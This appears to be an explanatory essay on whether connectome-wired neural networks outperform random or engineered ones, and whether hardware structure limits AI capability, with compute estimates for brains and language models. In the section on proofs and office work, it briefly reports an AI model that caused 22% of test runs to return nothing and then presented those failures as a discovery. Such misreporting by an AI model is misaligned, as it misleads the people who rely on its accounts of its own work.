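An earlier study, *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, found no such advantage for the wiring of worms or humans. Pircher and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Some networks were wired like the 369 neurons of a male roundworm, some followed patterns from human brain scans, and others were random. Within each experiment, the networks' accuracies differed by less than five percentage points, and the worm's wiring did no better than a random version of it.

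That random version did not preserve the number of partners each neuron had, which makes the result more convincing, because the worm network did no better than even a weak control. But the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since the worm network reached 93% on the digits and the study's random networks did well too. The human scans also didn't show which way connections run, so the researchers assigned the directions at random.

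Other researchers use the connectome as a reservoir, a network with loops and fixed connection weights. The input sets off activity in the reservoir, and training adjusts only a readout, a set of weights that combines the neurons' activity into an answer. Training can't correct poor wiring in the reservoir, so wiring should matter more here than in a fully trained network.

Some of these studies find an advantage. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2025) report in *Connectomes inform function* that reservoirs with fly wiring were better at predicting chaotic signals and at doing several tasks at once. Reservoirs made from scans of mammal brains became worse at handling several tasks when they were rewired.

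In other work the advantage is mainly robustness. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (McAllister, Houghton and colleagues, 2026) tested fly-wired reservoirs against equally sparse random networks on eight cognitive tasks. According to Cho and colleagues' summary, the raw scores were generally similar. But the fly's wiring coped better with the loss of neurons and with changes in the strength of the input or the connections. McAllister and colleagues found that an unusually large number of connections from neurons to themselves was enough to explain this. That can't explain the addition and language results, because the network used for those has only 101 self-connections and the rewiring left them all in place.

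A fly reservoir also has the fly's particular mix of strong and weak connections, which can help regardless of which neurons they connect. In *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction*, Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of wiring and weights by combining the fly's wiring with random weights and the fly's weights with random wiring. They estimated the fly's weights from the size of each synapse. The task was to predict the path of a small object moving under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon.

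Reservoirs with both the fly's wiring and its weights were least prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training data closely but predicting new data badly. The fly's weights contributed more to this than its wiring did. The position of each weight also mattered, because when Costi and colleagues shuffled the weights among the fly's connections, the reservoir did no better than one with the fly's weights on random wiring.

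The control did not preserve each neuron's number of partners, so even the small effect of wiring could come from the neurons with the most partners. The advantage also depended on the training method. Engineers commonly penalise large weights in the readout to prevent overfitting. When this penalty was strong, the reservoirs with both the fly's wiring and its weights nearly always had the highest error of the types tested.

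In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) compared networks wired like the connections among 100 regions of the human cortex with random networks, and tuned both equally carefully. A program searched for good settings over 3,000 rounds, separately for each type of network. They found that the two did not differ significantly in performance on six tasks that involved predicting chaotic signals.

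Tolle and colleagues note that earlier studies of human connectomes disagreed, with some finding better performance than random networks and others finding the same or worse. Differences in tuning could explain part of this disagreement. If biological wiring mainly makes a network less sensitive to its settings, it will outperform random wiring when the settings are poor, but its advantage will disappear when both networks are well tuned. However, a network of 100 brain regions leaves out the wiring between individual neurons, so this result may not apply to the fly.

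Changing the weights can also have a much larger effect than any of these differences in wiring. Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, kept the wiring of the worm and five other animals but used search programs to improve the weights. They measured how well the readout could reconstruct each of the last 50 inputs and added up the scores, for a maximum of 50. The worm network's total rose from 1.4 to 23.9, which shows that an animal's connectome, used unchanged, can be far from the best reservoir for an artificial task. They did not test shuffled wiring, so the result doesn't show whether the worm's wiring pattern contributed.

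### Comparison with engineered networks

Randomly wired networks can perform well, which makes them a serious competitor to networks wired like a fly brain. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) tested random wiring on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. Three of their networks scored 79.0% to 79.1%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used hand-designed network that needed about as much computing. They also note that Alan Turing described randomly connected machines in the 1940s, and that the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine of the late 1950s, used randomly connected photocells.

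Only the wiring of these networks was random. Each node applied a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, and the overall plan followed existing image networks. Xie and colleagues also found that networks made by the same random recipe had similar scores, while different recipes could give clearly different ones. In those networks, the general type of wiring mattered more than the exact connections. If the same is true of the fly, a network with the right share of two-way connections might do as well as the real connectome.

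Cho and colleagues compared the fly's wiring with only one conventional design, a fully connected network with about the same number of weights. The fully connected network averaged 8.7% on the language test, about half the score expected from guessing. A network can score that badly if it ranks the same description highest whatever the sensory input, so this one had probably failed to learn the task. Because it had a weight for every possible connection, it had only 5,058 units, compared with 166,700 in the fly network. It was also trained with the same settings as the fly network. A fully connected network tuned for the task might do much better.

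The fly network is also an extravagant way to add. Each update takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, and each sum takes 64 updates:

$$25.6 \text{ million} \times 2 \times 64 \approx 3.3 \text{ billion operations}$$

The network wired like a fly brain still gets 7% of the addition answers wrong, while a pocket calculator gets them all right. Addition is a reasonable way to compare how networks learn, but beating shuffled wiring by 25 percentage points doesn't make the fly's connectome a good design for arithmetic or language. Cho and colleagues did not test a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, or any other design that engineers would normally choose for these tasks. To compete, the fly's wiring would have to perform as well as these designs with the same training data and the same amount of computing, on tasks much larger than sums up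 to 100 and a hundred-word language.

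## Whether hardware structure limits how capable a machine can be

People who doubt that ordinary chips can match a brain may mean one of several things:

- Some hardware cannot compute what a brain computes, however long it runs.
- Ordinary chips could do the computation, but too slowly or expensively to be useful.
- Chips steer researchers towards algorithms that run well on them, so better algorithms go untried.

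Differences in wiring are often offered as support for the claim of impossibility, but they have much more to do with speed and cost.

### What any computer can compute

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out the steps of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine as data. Modern processors can do the same if they have enough memory. For example, the simulated 6502 ran the original chip's games on a computer with a completely different layout, though much more slowly.

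This argument extends to brains if a computer can calculate the brain's physical processes as accurately as necessary, and if the brain doesn't depend on infinitely fine detail. The second assumption seems likely because neurons are noisy. Some program would then reproduce a brain's behaviour to within the brain's own random variation, and a GPU with enough memory could run it. The number of dimensions in the chip's wiring would affect only how long the program took to run.

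The mathematician Roger Penrose rejects the first assumption. He argues that mathematical understanding involves a physical process that no computer can reproduce, but nobody has found such a process in the brain. Ordinary quantum effects would not qualify, because a conventional computer can simulate them, though sometimes extremely slowly.

The universality argument doesn't cover how to find the program or how fast it would run. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine that runs at 10¹² FLOP/s needs about 17 minutes to do what the brain does in one second. That delay might be acceptable for proving a theorem, but it would rule out physical tasks such as walking, where a robot has to react before it falls.

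A particular network can also have limits that its hardware does not. A transformer passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to solve, in a single pass, a problem that needs more sequential steps. Language models can solve such problems by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which requires no change to the chip.

### Dettmers's case against affordable progress

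Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has argued for a decade that hardware will stop machines from matching people. In 2015 he estimated that running a brain's algorithms takes at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Steven Byrnes replied in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021) that Dettmers had multiplied quantities he should have added.

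If a neuron has 1,000 synapses on 50 dendritic branches, processing every synapse and then every branch takes 1,050 steps. Multiplying the two numbers gives 50,000, which is too high because each synapse sits on only one branch. Byrnes made a similar correction for how the neuron keeps track of recent events, allowed for silent synapses, and got a total about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He meant this as a criticism of Dettmers's number and did not offer an estimate of his own.

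In a comment from about 2020, Dettmers, posting as tim_dettmers, went further and called human-level AI "physically impossible with classical computers". He expected chips to reach hard physical limits within a couple of years and models to improve little after that. He allowed for two more orders of magnitude, plus one or two from networks that are easier to divide among chips.

Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or roughly 6,000-fold over six years. That is close to the most growth Dettmers allowed for, but models improved far more than he expected.

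His later essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), relies less on the brain and more on the resources needed to improve computers. It starts from the principle that computation is physical. A processor has to bring distant information together before combining it. Smaller transistors let it combine information with little time and energy, but moving data still takes a lot of both. A chip's large caches use the same memory technology as its small ones but are slower because their contents are further away. Dettmers says designers could easily build a chip that performs 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s), but its memory could not supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

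He also argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose that each equal improvement in a model takes ten times as much computation as the one before. If the first costs $10 million and the price of computing stays fixed, the second costs $100 million and the third $1 billion. Each would cost $10 million if computing became ten times cheaper between improvements.

Dettmers thinks computing has stopped getting cheaper. He argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements in how engineers connect chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he forecast "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

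He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can do everything a person can, including physical work. Robots, like language models, seem to need exponentially more data for steady improvement, and data from the physical world is expensive to collect. He therefore expects AI to be useful and spread through the economy without becoming general or improving itself explosively.

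Dettmers compares the limits on chips with the limits on brains. Animals can have only as many neurons as their food can support, and he argues that human brains could not be larger because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains. A data centre's power supply depends on money and construction instead, so the biological limit doesn't tell us the limit for machines.

### The replies and the year since

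Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at Together AI, replied that engineers use existing chips badly. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his argument, leading training runs often achieve about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and running a finished model often achieves less than 10%. Fu added that the models people were using had been built on older hardware, so they did not show what the newest clusters could do.

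Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make training five times as efficient, which equals about 13 months of growth at 4.3-fold a year. Fu's reserve is therefore real but modest, unless better algorithms and more efficient number formats add to it. Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers's argument, because arithmetic units often sit idle until data arrives. Fu and Dettmers debated their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed that AI agents were already very useful. Dettmers has since said that an AI model wrote more than 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, working from his spoken thoughts.

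The claim that GPUs no longer improve can be tested by comparing the two NVIDIA chips used as examples so far, the H100 from 2022 and the current Rubin.

| | H100 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1 petaflop | 4 petaflops | 4-fold |
| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 6.5-fold |
| Power | 0.7 kW | 2.5 kW with data centre overheads | 3.6-fold |

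The improvement is substantial, and bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic, which eases the problem Dettmers emphasises, though he did expect memory to keep getting faster. But a Rubin also uses much more power. Its arithmetic per watt is only slightly better than the H100's in this table, although the comparison favours the H100, whose figure leaves out cooling and other overheads. Much of the gain comes from building a bigger device, which fits Dettmers's view that progress now requires more resources.

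Companies have so far been willing to buy more computing capacity. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, scoring higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

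Computation explains only part of that progress. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. A commenter notes that the strongest may have used more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If models trained with about a ninth as much computation can stay near the frontier, methods and data must matter a great deal.

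*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) argues that scale alone has already failed once. According to the essay, OpenAI and Microsoft built a huge supercomputer for GPT-4's successor, used all of it for one training run, and got a disappointing model. The author helped support a massive training run that year, but infers this conclusion largely from the companies' public behaviour. Even if the conclusion is right, a poor result from one way of using more hardware doesn't mean that capability has stopped rising.

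Falling prices also suggest that capable AI need not become unaffordable. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. This is consistent with exponential costs at the frontier, since the first model to reach a given level can be extremely expensive while one that matches it a year later can be cheap.

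A year after the essay, capability has not plateaued. Dettmers's forecast for scaling runs to the end of 2027, so it could still come true. If it does, progress would depend more on software, as he suggests when he warns that research could turn large data centres into a liability. A hardware slowdown would reflect limits on budgets and manufacturing, and would not show that machines need a brain's wiring.

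### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), machine learning researcher Sara Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential training methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly, and many in the field favoured other approaches. GPUs, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Hooker compares two projects that trained networks on the same image task. One in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores, and another a year later used two ordinary cores and four GPUs. This is good evidence that a shortage of suitable hardware can hold back an approach for decades, as it did with neural networks.

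The same thing could now be happening to designs that GPUs run badly. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an alternative way to recognise objects, whose operations do not fit well into matrix multiplication. Networks with sparse, irregular connections, such as those wired like a fly brain, also run badly on GPUs because they need data from scattered places in memory. A researcher who tries one may find that it learns well for its size but takes too long to train at a larger size. The researcher will probably abandon it, so nobody will learn how the large version would have performed.

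Later evidence suggests that chips influence even the details of successful models. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Sequoia Capital's notes to a podcast, Patel argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek shaped its model to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The model is a mixture of experts, so it contains many subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. Patel says that it runs poorly on Google's TPU chips. He also says that OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters at a time than Anthropic's do, which leads the two companies towards different hardware. These are an analyst's claims on an investor's podcast, but companies have a reason to design models to suit their chips, since a poor fit wastes expensive hardware.

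Algorithms also influence hardware. Dettmers reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs incorporate the findings of his research on low-precision numbers. Hardware and algorithms therefore adapt to each other, which makes an established pair harder to displace. A newcomer needs a better algorithm, a chip that runs it well and the software to connect them at about the same time.

Dettmers explains the transformer's success more favourably. He considers it close to physically optimal because it combines simple local computation with a simple way of gathering distant information. If moving data takes similar amounts of time and energy on any device, a good design for GPUs might be a good design in general. But he bases his argument on data movement in existing chips. A different network might be the most efficient on hardware that stores each weight beside the circuit that uses it.

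Hooker's argument gives no reason to assume that the losing ideas are better. Most would probably have failed on any hardware. To find out whether brain-like networks are an exception, researchers would have to train them and transformers on the same data, tune both with equal effort, and measure how many training examples and how much time and energy each needs. A network that needed far fewer examples would justify building chips for it, even if it ran slowly on a GPU.

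### Proofs and office work

Current AI systems are a more direct test of what flat, clocked chips can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes several of the most important in computer science. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do is NP-hard. Another proves that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. A third is a method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ steps, down from a record of about $n^{2.37}$.

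Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found that the proof used a completely new and bizarre construction, so the model had not just assembled known pieces. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI's help to read it.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof includes 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications are needed to calculate certain formulas. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls the conjecture a central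 algebraic relative of the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

People had failed to prove some of these statements for decades. Original mathematical reasoning therefore doesn't require three-dimensional wiring, spikes or as many synapses as a brain has. The proofs don't show that the same systems can do everything else a person can.

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did best at clearly defined tasks such as coding. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing, a mistake that a competent employee would have noticed.

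*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

Hardware structure may not explain these failures. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Training a new model should not overcome a fixed hardware limit.

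Fable 5.2's abilities are uneven, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that the business professor Ethan Mollick called the model "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very capable in some areas and much less capable in others. A single comparison with a brain therefore cannot describe how capable such a machine is.

### Why neuromorphic machines have not led

None of the leading results in mathematics, coding or language has come from a neuromorphic system, even though these systems resemble the brain more closely than GPUs do. This is weak evidence against their design, because they have had far less investment. GPUs benefited from a large games market, then from years of software development and enormous spending on AI. Neuromorphic machines also have fewer connections than the largest language models have parameters. Intel's Hala Point has room for 128 billion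 synapses, while those models have a trillion parameters or more.

Neuromorphic chips typically run networks of spiking neurons, which are hard to train. The standard training method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. But a spiking neuron either fires or stays silent, so a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Researchers get around this by treating the response as smooth during training, but that adds approximation and work. Neuromorphic chips also save the most energy when few neurons are active, whereas the networks that now perform best use dense arithmetic.

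The effects of investment and hardware structure are hard to separate, because investors had good reason to fund the hardware that already ran the best algorithms. A hardware lottery and a fair competition would both produce this pattern. Neuromorphic chips are also mostly flat silicon, so their record provides little evidence about three-dimensional wiring.

When the same network runs on different hardware, its speed can change, but the quality of its answers stays the same apart from small rounding differences, because the weights and the program determine the answers. For example, Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with memory spread among the arithmetic units. It runs the same kinds of language model as a GPU and can produce words much faster.

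### Running a model at reading speed

We can now use existing models to calculate how much computing a capable machine needs. When Dettmers wrote his essay, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was among the leading open-weight models (models anyone can download), and he preferred it to one of Anthropic's models for coding. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

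Each parameter in use takes one multiplication and one addition. People read about 240 words a minute, or four words a second, and four words are about 5.3 tokens. Producing text at that speed therefore takes

$$2 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \times 5.3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

This is about 3,000 times less than Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ and 30 times less than the bottom of his range. The calculation leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the earlier text, which can raise the total around tenfold for a very long document. Models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer. If a model generated 100 hidden tokens for each one the reader saw, it would need about 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to produce visible text at the same speed, which is still far below 10¹⁵.

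Newer models don't change the comparison much. A model running at reading speed without hidden reasoning would have to use about 94 trillion parameters per token to need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The memory requirements are just as modest. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K2 Thinking takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on two Rubins. To serve one reader, the chips must fetch about 85 gigabytes of weights per second, or 0.4% of one Rubin's memory bandwidth. By comparison, an emulation of a human brain that used 8 bytes per synapse would need about 14,000 Rubins to store the synapses.

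So 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is not necessary for writing useful text and code. This is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, because he was looking for an amount that is enough for everything a brain does. The model's weights also stay fixed while it runs, so the calculation doesn't include learning.

### Training and a human lifetime

A brain's learning can be compared with a model's training by counting the computation in a whole lifetime. A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform

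$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

by that age. Training a model takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, two to run the network and four to work out and apply the corrections. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, the model on which the Thinking version builds, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the later stages of training.

The last column of the table uses 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. David Dalrymple's estimate of 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, which accounts for the chemistry of learning, gives the same total.

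| Model | Training computation | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 0.03 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | at most 10²⁶ | at most 100 | at most 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 940 | 9 |

The figures for models are also rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that researchers often have to estimate training computation from what hardware a company used and for how long, and that the totals are not adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. About half of the notable models have no figure.

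If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, leading developers already train models with far more computation than a person's brain performs in 32 years, yet the models still make mistakes that a competent employee would not. A lack of computation would then be a poor explanation for those mistakes. If learning takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, most models have been trained with less computation than a brain performs in 32 years, and more might help a good deal.

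The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has an elaborate structure that natural selection produced over hundreds of millions of years, while a model usually starts from random weights. Some of a model's training may substitute for the structure a person inherits.

People also learn from much less text than language models do. Someone reading 240 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read 2.7 billion words in 32 years. Kimi K2 was trained on nearly 12 trillion words, more than 4,000 times as many. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that AI systems learn so slowly and inefficiently that making them larger will not produce general intelligence, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

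Language models learn much less efficiently than people, though counting words exaggerates the gap because people also learn from decades of sight, sound and touch. Scaling could still succeed, because a method that needs thousands of times as much text can produce excellent results where the text exists, or where a computer can check practice answers, as in mathematics. The inefficiency matters most in fields where examples are scarce or depend on unwritten judgement, which fits the pattern in Epoch's tests.

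Physical skill is the hardest case for a lifetime comparison. A child practises moving a body from birth, and every attempt gives immediate feedback. A robot can gather such experience only as fast as its motors move, unless it practises in a sufficiently realistic simulation. Faster chips speed up only the simulation. Dettmers may therefore be right that physical work will lag behind, but the obstacle he identifies is the cost of data, and brain-like wiring would not remove it.

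### Parameters against synapses

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections while large language models have a trillion at most. Yet he said GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. He suggested that models might have a better learning algorithm than brains.

A human brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as a model such as Kimi K2 has parameters. The difference in storage is similar. The model's trillion four-bit parameters take up half a terabyte, compared with 60 to 600 terabytes for the brain's synapses at the highest estimate of 4.7 bits each. If a synapse holds only one bit of learned information, the brain's total falls to between 12.5 and 125 terabytes, still at least 25 times the model's.

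Hinton is clearly right that a machine can hold more of the facts people write down than any person can, even with far fewer connections than a brain. A machine can answer detailed questions about medicine, law, chemistry and thousands of other subjects in dozens of languages, which no person can do. A low parameter count therefore doesn't prove that a machine holds little knowledge.

But most of a brain's synapses serve vision, movement, the memory of particular places and events, and everything else an animal needs, rather than storing facts of this kind. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to store the ability to tie a shoelace or recognise a friend's walk, so there is no total for human knowledge to compare with the model's.

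A better explanation for the difference in connections may be that a brain must learn quickly from few examples, while a model must compress many examples into limited memory. Hinton had pointed out years earlier that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, which works out to 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Kimi K2 had about 15 tokens of training text for every parameter. Training by gradient descent seems to be very good at compression. The evidence that people need far less text than models suggests that the brain's method is better at learning from few examples.

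Digital hardware also adds to the model's advantage. Thousands of chips can hold copies of the same weights, process different texts at the same time and combine their corrections into one set of weights. That is how a model processes 4,000 lifetimes of reading in a few months. People can't pool what they learn this way, because nobody can copy synapses from one brain to another.
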